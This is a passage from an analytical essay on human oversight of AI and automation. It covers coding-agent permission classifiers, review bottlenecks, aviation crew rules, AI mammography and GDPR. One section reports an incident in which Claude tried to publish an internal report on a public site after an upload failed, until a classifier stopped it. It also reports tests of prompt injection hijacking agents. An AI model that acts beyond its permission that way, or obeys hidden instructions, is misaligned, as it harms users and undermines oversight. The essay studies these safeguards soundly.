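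The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and a user can easily watch for that long. The longest 0.1 percent lasted more than 45 minutes by January 2026, up from less than 25 minutes the previous autumn. Mackworth's radar experiments suggest why few people can watch closely for that long. The increase was steady and didn't jump whenever Anthropic released a better model, so growing trust and more ambitious tasks probably contributed. The length of these longest turns fell slightly after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

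Claude also stopped on its own to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason, in 35 percent of cases, was to offer a choice between approaches. This returns some decisions to the user, but the agent chooses which ones. It won't ask when it is confidently wrong, and the same weakness arises when a machine's confidence determines which X-rays a radiologist sees.

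### One dangerous command

In August 2026 Anthropic stopped making manual approval the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. Each action instead goes to a classifier, a program that allows or blocks it (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). The classifier is meant to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's own environment. After a block, Claude usually looks for a safer method or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, the tool returns to manual approval. Manual approval remained the default for large organisations, though Anthropic planned to change that too.

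Anthropic's first piece of evidence was that users approved 97 percent of permission prompts. That doesn't prove they were careless, because most of the commands were probably safe, as the company acknowledges, and an attentive reviewer would approve nearly all of those too. The settings users chose are stronger evidence. In June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skipped all permission checks, and 62 percent of users had at some point either used that mode or told Claude to stop asking about a type of command.

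An experiment gave more direct evidence. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, then recorded whether the tester approved it. (Nothing dangerous ran if they did.) The testers blocked 143 of these commands, or 13.6 percent, and the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the rest:

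| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the testers or the classifier could block a command, together they would have caught 943, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers blocked about 15 percent of the commands that the classifier also caught, but only 5 percent of those it missed. Six is a small number, but it suggests that the commands the classifier missed were also unusually hard for people to spot. A human check adds least when the person and the machine miss the same cases.

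The testers also went from blocking about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This looks like the decline expected in people watching for something rare, though testers who saw more prompts may have differed in other ways, such as working faster.

### How far the experiment goes

The testers were working on somebody else's code in a test environment, where they would have lost nothing if a database had been deleted. A developer whose own work was at risk would have had more reason to read the prompt. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful than usual.

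The conclusion that people add almost nothing depends heavily on how badly the people in this experiment did. If they had caught half of the commands that the classifier missed, the two together would have caught 995, or 94.5 percent. That would be a real improvement, though it might not justify interrupting developers all day. The experiment therefore shows that hurried approval is a poor safeguard, but not that a person with only five important prompts to read would do as badly.

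Anthropic also says little about false alarms. A classifier that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command, so the 89 percent is hard to judge without knowing how many safe commands were blocked by mistake. Gusto, a payroll company, found at least one block in about 10 percent of its sessions, but that doesn't show how many blocks were justified.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest, because its customers get more out of an agent that doesn't have to wait for them. It reports that team and enterprise customers who adopted auto mode produced about 25 percent more pull requests. Anthropic designed the product, commissioned the safety tests and chose which ones to publish, though that doesn't make the results wrong.

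Its evidence from real use comes from sessions that safety systems had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own modes, and people doing riskier work may have been more likely to keep manual approval.

Outside companies ran some of the other tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response. Its miss rate on those attacks and a separate set that Anthropic had not seen fell from 12 to 7 percent. Trajectory Labs tested whether instructions hidden in a web page or file could hijack an agent. None of the attacks worked on three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09 percent on average worked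 on Anthropic's latest models without it, which left the classifier almost nothing to prevent. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative because hidden instructions succeeded 19 percent of the time when it had full access, compared with about 6 percent when Codex's own automatic reviewer checked its actions.

This evidence doesn't fully rule out the possibility that an AI checker may share the blind spots of the agent it checks. In the main experiment, the vendor planted the dangerous commands, so the result doesn't measure how well the classifier catches mistakes that Claude tends to make. The classifier has caught some of those mistakes. When an upload to an internal drive failed at Anthropic, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and the classifier stopped it. But these examples don't show how many similar mistakes the classifier missed.

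In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most of its apps on individual and team plans. However, the tests it had published were of Claude Code, where a developer can usually restore an earlier version of a file. Someone who uses an agent for correspondence can't recall an email once a customer has read it, so the change needs separate evidence of how often people and the classifier catch mistakes in such work. Anthropic still recommends that people manually review actions that could affect important live systems.

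### Why people reject plans

The same users who approved 97 percent of individual commands rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude presented. The bank's developer might be asked to approve a line of code that searches 200 files and changes every match, and may not see at a glance what it will do. A plan might propose rounding each repayment to the nearest cent and adding the difference to the last one, and the developer can tell whether that is what the bank wants.

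Plans also come up less often, and users can reject one for reasons unrelated to danger, such as changing their mind or wanting a simpler version. The 39 percent therefore doesn't measure how often people catch errors, or show that they are thirteen times better at reviewing plans than commands. It does show that they don't approve everything automatically and still use the decision to steer the work.

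If people have limited attention, asking them about a few decisions they understand is likely to make oversight more effective than asking about every command. But a good plan can still lead to a harmful action, so someone or something has to check the steps too. The report that Claude tried to publish on a public website was supposed to go to an internal drive, and no one reviewing the plan would have seen any mention of the website.

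### Is there a general drift?

Coding agents are only one kind of product, and their users may be unusually keen to delegate. Since February 2025, Anthropic has also published the Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, which sorts conversations into "augmentation" and "automation". In augmentation, people learn something, work through a task with Claude over several rounds, or ask for feedback. In automation, they either hand over a task with little discussion, which Anthropic calls "directive" use, or mainly pass back results, such as error messages, so that Claude can continue.

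The figures for ordinary chat changed direction during 2025:

| Data from | Augmentation | Automation | Directive use alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% |

Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) noted in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that automation exceeded augmentation for the first time in August. But they had also changed the AI model that classified the conversations. When they reran the August data with an older classifier, automation came out at 45 percent instead of 49, so the new classifier may account for as much as half of the rise since January.

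By November, augmentation had regained most of the share it had lost. Anthropic (2026) suggested that new features, such as memory and file creation, had encouraged people to collaborate with Claude. It still thought the underlying trend was towards automation, because automation remained above its January level. Three measurements are weak evidence for a trend, especially as the classifier had changed again. In February 2026, Anthropic found that augmentation in chat had risen slightly further. These measurements don't show chat users steadily handing over more of their work.

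But people were also moving work out of chat, so augmentation's share of chat tasks could recover while its share of all tasks fell. Suppose people bring 100 tasks to chat, and 50 count as augmentation. Twenty of the 100 involve coding, and only eight of those are augmentation. If the coding tasks move to an agent, 42 of the 80 tasks left in chat are augmentation, which raises the share in chat to 52.5 percent. If only four of the coding tasks are still augmentation once an agent does them, the overall share falls from 50 to 46 percent.

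There is some evidence of this drift toward automation. In a sample of coding work from April 2025, Anthropic (2025) classified 79 percent of Claude Code conversations as automation, compared with 49 percent in chat. In the February 2026 data, coding was moving from chat to more automated channels, but automation fell sharply in the traffic that reaches Claude through other companies' software and developers' tools. This may be partly because Claude Code, which splits each job into many small requests, had become a large share of that traffic. Whatever the reason, the drop doesn't fit a simple drift toward automation.

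In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic used another measure, a five-point scale of how much Claude decides for itself. This is closer to autonomy than the older categories, which counted "translate this paragraph" as automation even though it leaves fairly little to decide. For 26 of 31 kinds of output, Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork (Anthropic's agent for office work). The average difference was 0.37 points. About two-thirds of it came from people delegating the same tasks more fully, and the rest from differences in what they asked for. A typical blog post took 13 rounds of discussion in chat and Cowork but a single instruction in Claude Code.

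The gap remained when both products used the same model, so better models alone can't explain it. Product design probably matters, because a coding agent encourages users to assign tasks more than a chat window does. But people who want to delegate may simply choose Claude Code. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow the same people as they switched from one product to the other.

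### More code than people can review

If developers no longer check each step, a colleague can still review the finished pull request. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to this review at one software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by pull requests merged per engineer. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

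The company came close to its target after ten months. A developer's output rose by about 12 percent when they first started using AI and kept rising with practice. The additional pull requests were larger, and longer working hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. By the end, the company labelled about 90 percent of its pull requests as written by AI.

Reviewers could not keep up. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and reviewers increasingly approved them without comment. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

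People can review more code than before and still make a smaller share of the decisions to accept it. If the company used to produce 100 pull requests in some period and now produces 200, these percentages mean that people used to review 89 and now review about 136, while the number that no person reviews has risen from 11 to about 64.

The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, as did the rate of fixes after merging, so reviewing less may have done little harm. But with twice as many pull requests, a flat rate means about twice as many reversals. The measure also misses faults that nobody has found yet, and the steepest growth came near the end of the study, which left less time to find them. The study covered one company with an unlimited budget for AI tools, which He and colleagues expect to show larger gains than a typical firm.

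Public projects show a similar but smaller effect. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public software from AI developers and other organisations. People typically reviewed a smaller share of pull requests with traces of AI authorship than of those without, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. They also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on every kind of pull request, including those without such traces. This could be because reviewers paid less attention or because the code was better.

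Most developers who use AI in code review still take some part in the review themselves. In the survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 percent used AI to help them understand pull requests. Depending on the use, 39 to 46 percent had it draft review comments with a person in the loop, and 13 to 23 percent let it comment autonomously. Interviews suggested that developers had turned to AI review because of the flood of pull requests, rather than AI review having caused the flood.

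### Seventeen times the typing

Slow human review may also explain why so much new code has led to so little new software. Demirer and colleagues compared more than 100,000 GitHub developers before and after they adopted AI tools, matching each with a similar developer from a year earlier. For people who had adopted autocomplete and both kinds of agent, they estimated these changes:

| What the researchers counted | Compared with no AI tools |
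|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at nearly every stage between writing code and releasing it. The researchers explain this with a model in which each stage combines human effort with the previous stage's output. They estimate a low *elasticity of substitution* between the two, 0.25, which means that neither can easily make up for a shortage of the other.

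A simplified version shows what that implies. Let *X* be the amount of code, *H* the human effort that goes into reviewing and combining it, and *Y* the output of that stage, with *X* and *H* equally important and both starting at 1. An elasticity of 0.25 gives

*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

Doubling both code and human effort doubles output, but doubling the code alone raises it by 21 percent. Ten times as much code alone raises output by 26 percent, and adding even more code has no noticeable further effect.

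The model fits the pattern, but the researchers inferred the human bottleneck from the shrinking gains and did not observe reviewers at work. The gains could also shrink because developers release software on a fixed schedule and put more into each release, or because much of the extra code is not worth releasing. The last explanation has some support, since the number of new applications rose in the marketplaces the researchers studied, but total use of new applications in their first three months did not.

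If code review really is the bottleneck, reviewers' work becomes more valuable, because output can hardly grow without them. It also becomes the most profitable work left to automate. A firm that sees finished code waiting for review will be tempted to treat the reviewers as the problem, and the software company in He and colleagues' study had already begun to automate their work.

### Out of the loop, or further up it?

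Developers have lost control of some decisions but not others. The bank's developer no longer chooses most of the lines in the program and, unless the bank kept the older setting, has not had to approve most of the commands since August 2026. The developer still chooses which bug to fix and can reject the plan.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimated how users and Claude divided decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished, but only about 20 percent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

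This supports the view that people have moved up to broader decisions, as does the finding that users' knowledge still matters. Sessions in which the user seemed to be a novice at the task ended in clearly verified success 15 percent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 percent for users at an intermediate level or above. Each instruction from an expert led to about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. The relevant knowledge was more about the problem than about programming. For example, an accountant who knows how the books should balance can direct Claude well without having written code.

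Like the loan officer who sets lending rules, a developer who moves up has to see the results as well as choose the goal, which means understanding the finished program well enough to notice when it does the wrong thing. The evidence on review is less encouraging, because a growing number of changes reach the main program without any person having read them. Tests can replace some of that reading, but they will catch a repayment that is a cent short only if somebody thought to test for it, and the agent increasingly writes the tests too.

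Moving up is also easier for people who already have senior jobs. In a study by He and colleagues, developers at every seniority level increased their output by similar proportions, so there is little sign that juniors use the tools badly. Yet Wilmers and colleagues report that at Anthropic, the share of hiring that went to junior technical jobs fell as agents spread, and managers looked more for judgement and less for implementation skill. If other companies follow, the software industry could develop the "missing junior loop" that Catalini and colleagues predict, and there may be fewer people able to succeed the developers who now make 70 percent of the planning decisions.

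People may not keep that 70 percent either. The study gives one average for seven months, so it doesn't show whether the share is changing. Planning and execution are also harder to separate than the two percentages suggest. When Claude offers three approaches and the developer picks the second, the developer has made a planning decision, but from a list that Claude wrote. Engelbart's Joe was in much the same position in 1962 when he answered his computer's questions.

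## Where have people kept control, and why?

Coding agents took over much of the work of programming within a few years. In some other fields, engineers have promised full automation for decades, but people still make the important decisions.

### Mindell's forty years of examples

David Mindell, an MIT historian of engineering and a qualified pilot, made the best-known case that machines don't naturally progress towards working alone. His 2015 book *Our Robots, Ourselves* examined vehicles for the deep sea, space and the air. Hathaway's review, which has the same title, quotes his phrase "myth of linear progress" for the belief that technology moves from direct human involvement to remote control and then to full autonomy.

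Undersea vehicles turned out to be more useful with even a little human contact than with none, according to MIT News' *Robots and us*. Engineers had expected fully automatic submersibles to replace risky dives, but communications improved too. Some of the vehicles' autonomy had only made up for the lack of a connection to people on the surface. For example, a vehicle has to choose which rock to examine if it can't send a picture to a geologist who could choose instead.

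The Apollo programme also began with plans for automatic flights that would carry astronauts as passengers. In a talk transcribed by VoiceTube, a video-learning site, Mindell recalled that the computer's engineers imagined an interface with two buttons, one to go to the Moon and one to come home. The astronauts objected. They got many controls and landed the spacecraft themselves. Mindell called this "the perfect 5", referring to level 5 on Sheridan's ten-level scale, at which the computer acts only if a person approves.

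These examples refute the idea that people always leave the loop. But they come from expeditions that are rare and very expensive, so an operator's wages are a tiny part of the budget and a mistake can ruin the whole expedition. A bank with 10,000 loan applications is in nearly the opposite position. Mindell's test is also easy to pass, because it requires only that a driver or pilot be "somewhere in the network".

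Mindell applied the argument to cars and predicted that Google's fully driverless model would not be the most successful one. By 2025, Waymo was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week with nobody at the wheel. Its staff give remote guidance when the software has trouble with a situation, but the software does the driving. Far more cars have systems that assist a driver, so Mindell may still be right if success is measured by the number of cars. But he was too confident that cars would develop as underwater vehicles had.

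### The third seat

Airliners are a better test, because airlines operate millions of flights a year and have a strong incentive to save on wages. Whitley (2022) recounts in *Airlines want you to get comfortable with flying without a co-pilot* that a 1950s cockpit typically held a captain, a co-pilot, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Better equipment made the last three unnecessary, but the two pilots have kept control.

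The flight engineer, who managed the engines and other systems, took the longest to remove. In 1948 American regulators required one on every transport aircraft with a take-off weight above 80,000 pounds. In 1965 the Federal Aviation Administration replaced that rule with an assessment of each aircraft's workload, and it soon approved two-person crews for the DC-9 and the Boeing 737. Pilots' unions fought the change airline by airline. Arbitrators kept a third person on United's 737s, and pilots at Wien, an Alaskan airline, went on strike in 1977 when the company cut its crews to two. According to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*, United flew the 737 with three-person crews until 1981, and union pressure nearly put a third seat in the newer 757 too.

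In March 1981 the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) called off a walkout in return for an independent inquiry, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)*. McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf (1981) weighed the arguments for and against three-person crews in *Report of The President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement*. Supporters wanted a third person to help look for other aircraft, assist at busy moments and provide cover if a pilot collapsed. Opponents replied that newer systems had reduced the workload, and that a third person with little to do would get bored and distract the other two.

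The task force concluded that a third crew member "would not be justified in the interest of safety". Its main evidence was that jets with two-person crews, in service since the mid-1960s, had a safety record at least as good as jets with three. Two-person crews flew 42 percent of scheduled passenger departures in 1980, when American airlines had no fatal accident in more than four million passenger flights. Because neither crew size had a fatal accident that year, the 1980 figures can't be used to tell which was safer, and in the older record the aircraft differed as well as the crews. McLucas and colleagues also noticed that pilots tended to trust whichever crew size they were used to.

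ALPA's *Aviation's Safeguard* says the union accepted two-person crews only after rigorous testing had proved them safe. The paper omits that ALPA had just lost the inquiry it had demanded. ALPA delayed the change at United by about 13 years. If the task force was right, keeping a third crew member on those 737s preserved a job but added no useful judgement.

### Why there are still two

European rules require two pilots at the controls of every jet airliner. Aircraft makers want to let one sleep during the cruise while the other flies alone, which might allow two pilots to make a long flight that now needs three. In 2022, Whitley reported that more than 40 countries had asked the United Nations' aviation body for help making single-pilot flight safe, and that Europe's regulator thought it could begin in 2027.

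The regulator, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, or EASA, has since become much more cautious. It concluded in 2025 that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that one pilot in the cruise was as safe as two. It based this on research by Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, who studied a plan in which one pilot would be alone for up to two and a half hours. They found several problems:

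- **Mistakes.** In one simulator session, the lone pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion. The crew corrected the mistake only after the resting pilot returned and they worked through the decision together.
- **Sleepiness.** A person's thinking can be impaired for up to 35 minutes after waking, so a pilot whose engine fails may have to wait that long for a fully alert colleague.
- **Illness.** A simulation suggested that a fellow pilot takes about 90 seconds to notice that a colleague is incapacitated. Existing sensors are less reliable, especially when the signs are subtle.
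- **Toilet breaks.** Healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between them on average.

This means safety has not been proven, but it does not show that the flights would be dangerous. The aircraft makers had not given Rutten and colleagues details of the systems they planned, so the researchers could not assess them. Proof is also harder to get than it was in 1981, when jets with two-person crews already had a record of about fifteen years. No airline can build a similar record with one pilot while the rules forbid it. EASA plans to test new cockpit technology with both pilots present, which will provide some evidence, but not about what happens when one of them is asleep.

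Less money may also be at stake than in the dispute over the flight engineer. The researchers found that most of an airline's costs would not change unless regulators also let pilots work longer hours, and the new equipment and training would cost extra.

### Insurers, passengers and unions

Private jets give some idea of what happens when regulators relax a two-pilot rule. From 1984 the FAA allowed trained pilots to fly certain two-pilot Cessna Citations alone. The FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026) ended this in September 2026, after the agency found falsified records and other violations by training companies. The agency also reported that these two-pilot Citations, when flown by one pilot, had about twice the accident rate of similar Citations also flown by one pilot.

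That comparison doesn't show what a second pilot would have prevented, because both groups had a single pilot. The FAA also calculated the rate per aircraft, not per hour flown, so aircraft that flew more would look more dangerous. A month later, the head of the FAA supported looking for another way to permit such flights, according to *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations* (Daleo, 2026).

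Insurers were already charging for the risk of flying with one pilot. AssuredPartners, an American broker, reports that some insurers limit liability cover for jets flown by one pilot, or refuse to cover the larger ones. It describes the accident studies as mixed. One older study found 2.7 times as many Citation accidents with a single pilot, while others found little difference. In *Insuring single pilot jets with co-pilots*, published by AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, the broker advises some owners to buy single-pilot cover at a higher premium. An owner can therefore compare that premium with the cost of a second pilot. Airlines don't have that choice, so insurers have had less chance to influence them.

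Passengers are wary too. AIPA's *Passengers reject single-pilot flights* reports a poll in which 89 percent of Australians said they would feel less safe with one pilot. AIPA is a pilots' union, and cheaper tickets might change some minds, but a Boeing executive also told the conference covered by Whitley that the psychological barriers were "probably harder than the technological barriers".

Unions have tried to turn this unease into policy. In December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined the pilots' campaign, bringing in cabin crew, engineers and air traffic controllers, according to the ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*. These workers have jobs to protect, but their argument about cross-checking could still be right.

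The legal minimum of two pilots probably does more than any of these to keep the second pilot in the cockpit. Every airline has to pay for two, so none can undercut the others by dropping one.

The autopilot does most of the steering in the cruise, but the two pilots still decide where to divert, how to avoid a storm and what to do about a failed engine. Their presence doesn't guarantee that they will decide well. Whitley uses Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed 228 people, to show how quickly a flight can go wrong. Two pilots were already at the controls when its speed readings failed, and they let the aircraft stall. The crash is better evidence for Bainbridge's argument about unpractised skills than for any particular crew size.

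### Hinton's radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people "should stop training radiologists now". He thought machines would read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten.

In 2025, American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology. The Mayo Clinic, a large hospital group, had more than 400 radiologists, about 55 percent more than in 2016. Hinton said in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

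He was talking about one task, and radiologists have others, such as advising doctors, choosing the right scan and performing biopsies. Doctors have also been ordering more scans. If software halves the time needed to read a scan and doctors order twice as many, hospitals need just as many radiologists to read them. But job numbers don't show who makes the diagnosis, because a hospital could employ more radiologists while each one decided less.

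A Swedish trial gives better evidence about the decision itself. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of reading breast scans. The researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to one or the other, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. In the standard method, two radiologists read each scan. In the other, an AI program first assessed the scan and determined whether one radiologist or two should read it.

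The main measure was the rate of *interval cancers*, those found between one screening and the next. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) gives this as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, so the AI method passed the trial's test of being no worse. The researchers also measured *sensitivity*, here the share of cancers found at screening out of all those found then or before the next screening was due. The approximate numbers of cancers follow from these figures:

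| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | about 340 | about 260 |
| Interval cancers | about 82 | about 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists with AI found about 80 more cancers at screening than those without it, and epocrates, a medical reference service, gives the same rate of false alarms for both groups. But only about 11 fewer cancers were found between screenings, a difference small enough to be chance. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have been detected before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have done any harm, and the trial can't yet show how many.

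This result is better than that of the experiment in which seeing an AI program's predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The Swedish researchers also used the AI to divide up the work, which may have helped. Their trial shows that people did better with AI than without it, but it doesn't prove complementarity in the strict sense because they did not test the AI alone.

The radiologists also had 44 percent less reading to do, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026), which bases the figure on earlier results from the trial. The standard method takes about 2,000 readings for every 1,000 women. A 44 percent cut leaves about 1,120, so about 880 of the women must have had only one reader. A radiologist still looked at every scan, but the AI decided which scans a second radiologist would also read.

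In both radiology and aviation, a second professional checks the work of the first, and there have been similar proposals to replace most of those checks with a machine. EASA refused to approve the one for airliners. Radiologists could try it safely because a scan can wait and a hospital can call back a woman whose result was wrong. They could also count the cancers afterwards in two large groups. An airline can't run that kind of trial on passengers.

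Some eye screening has gone further toward automation. Since the early 2010s, software in Scotland's programme for people with diabetes has cleared images that show no sign of disease, and human graders check the rest. In 2018 American regulators authorised a program called IDx-DR to detect diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading the image. Its maker accepted liability for the program's mistakes. Doctors may have kept other decisions partly because they would be blamed for errors, but this case suggests that a company can take the blame when its software makes the decision.

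### A tool for typographers

Licensed professionals such as pilots and radiologists have some power to resist machines they dislike. Scandinavian unions tried to give other workers a say before the machines were built.

*Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) traces this approach, called participatory design, to projects that researchers and unions began in the late 1970s. The unions feared that computers would replace skilled workers or leave them with less skilled jobs. The researchers proposed treating the computer as a tool that a skilled worker controls, rather than a system that the worker serves.

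The best-known project, UTOPIA, ran from 1981 to 1985. Nordic graphic workers' unions joined Swedish and Danish researchers to design computer tools for laying out newspaper pages and preparing pictures. Typographers can't easily describe a skill they use mostly with their hands and eyes, so the researchers built mock-ups from paper, plywood and slide projectors. The typographers acted out their work with the mock-ups and changed whatever got in the way. The project team then worked with Liber, a Swedish state-owned publisher that was developing a commercial system, and the newspaper Aftonbladet tried out the picture-editing part.

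Liber's system never became widely used. In 1985, Apple's Macintosh, a laser printer and a program called PageMaker made it possible to lay out pages for much less money. Journalists and designers could now do the layout themselves, and newspapers needed far fewer typographers. Layout tools remained under skilled human control, but most of the workers Liber's system was meant for lost the work.

UTOPIA also depended on conditions that are hard to reproduce. Its unions were strong, and Swedish law gave workers a say in major workplace changes. Neither could stop a newspaper from buying cheaper equipment made in California. Elmqvist and colleagues want to revive participatory design for AI, but they concede that no community can realistically take part in training a model that costs more than a billion dollars, so they concentrate on systems that other organisations build on top of such models.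 That gives workers some influence over how AI fits into their jobs, but very little over what the next model will be able to do.

### Firms that brought people back

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the usual example of a firm that automated too much and changed its mind. In February 2024 it announced that an AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that too much emphasis on cost had lowered the quality of service. Klarna began recruiting people so that customers could always speak to a human.

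The reversal was smaller than many accounts suggest. Klarna kept the assistant, and in November 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 human agents, more than before. Klarna brought people back for customers whom the assistant served badly or who wanted to talk to a person, while the assistant kept answering ordinary questions.

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia made a fuller reversal, on a smaller scale. In 2025 it cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an automated voice system. The finance workers' union challenged the cuts, saying that calls were increasing. In August the bank apologised, admitted that it still needed the jobs, and offered them back. The staffing mistake led to longer queues within weeks, and the union pointed it out. If the system had instead given callers subtly bad advice, the bank might have taken much longer to notice.

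### What kept people there

The cases differ on five conditions that might protect human control:

| | Airline pilots | Radiologists in breast screening | Newspaper typographers | Klarna's agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible, costly failure | Yes | Yes, but often delayed | No | Partly |
| Clear liability | Yes | Yes | Little at stake | Little at stake |
| Organised profession | Strong | Strong | Strong | Weak |
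| Barrier to cheaper rivals | Legal minimum crew | Medical licensing | None that lasted | None |
| Evidence that people add something | Cross-checks in simulators | No test of the AI alone | Mostly untested | Complaints about quality |
| What people kept | Most major decisions | The diagnosis, usually without a second reader | Layout, but in other hands | Difficult cases |

The typographers had a strong union, but it couldn't protect them from a cheaper way of doing the work. Legal protection and public fear of crashes weren't enough to keep flight engineers in the cockpit either. Flight engineers are usefully compared with second pilots, who worked in the same industry, with the same passengers, many of the same unions and much the same liability. The clearest difference is the evidence that each was needed. By 1981, years of flights suggested that a third crew member added little to safety,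 while the research for EASA found several things that the second pilot does better than any existing machine.

This suggests that real complementarity matters most, and that the other conditions mainly give people time to find out whether it exists. The conclusion is tentative, because four or five cases are too few to separate the effects of five conditions that tend to occur together. People are also more likely to organise, legislate and sue over work in which failure can kill someone.

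In *When Not to Automate*, Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), researchers at the Spanish bank Santander, turn similar conditions into a procedure. The first step is to check whether automating a job brings a net benefit of at least 15 percent. The second is to score four risks from 0 to 1: loss of unwritten know-how, loss of the ability to cope when systems fail, exposure to regulation, and loss of trust. A score of 0.70 or more on any of them rules out full automation.

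The bank's next step depends on which risk was too high. If the know-how or the ability to cope is at risk, the bank keeps the human role. In the example of a branch adviser, customers' trust scores 0.90, so the adviser still decides, with help from AI. In the example of a British loan-approval job, exposure to regulation scores 0.85, so the AI does the work and a person supervises, which means that regulation may protect only a supervisory role under this scheme.

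The procedure also gives a warning when AI does at least 80 percent of a process, measured by time, but the warning is cancelled if the law requires a human at any step. In the researchers' example of a loan process, AI does exactly 80 percent of the work and a person supervises the assessment of the borrower. No warning appears, even if that person never catches a bad loan. This shows how easily a bank could count a person's presence as control. It doesn't show what Santander or any other bank does, because Rodríguez Arias and colleagues chose the weights by agreement within their laboratory and tested the procedure on stylised jobs.

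### Which cases get chosen

Mindell chose examples in which people stayed involved, while writers who argue that augmentation repeatedly turns into automation tend to choose mortgages, chess and coding agents. Suppose that over several decades people stopped making the main decision in 30 of 100 kinds of computer-assisted work. A writer with ten examples could find that change in all of them or in none, depending on whether they came from those 30 or the other 70.

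The bias probably favours cases where people lost control, because successful tools stop attracting attention. Architects have designed buildings on screens for decades, and accountants have used spreadsheets since 1979. Both still make many of the same decisions, but hardly anybody writes about them as examples of people keeping control. A fair test would list the tools in use at some date, regardless of what happened later, and track who makes a particular decision with each. The data on American car loans come closest, because they cover many lenders at once, and they show little movement towards automation between 2018 and 2022.

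The choice of date can also make human control look more lasting than it was. In 1975, the third seat in the cockpit of United's 737s seemed to prove that a union could keep people there, and in 2005, freestyle chess seemed to prove that people would keep improving the machines' play.

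## Do legal requirements for human oversight work?

An inspector can enforce the rule on airline crews by counting the pilots. Counting people is much less useful for enforcing newer laws that try to keep people in charge of decisions about loans, benefits and medical care, because a person can be present without deciding anything.

### A right to a person

The best-known of these rules is Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

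Article 22 has wide exceptions. A company may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards. Under the first two exceptions, the company must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. So a bank whose software decides on the baker's loan within seconds may be acting legally. Article 22 mostly entitles the baker to ask for an officer's intervention after the software has refused the loan, and doesn't require an officer to take part in the original decision.

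The word "solely" causes most of the trouble. If an officer clicks "refuse" every time the software recommends it, has the software decided alone?

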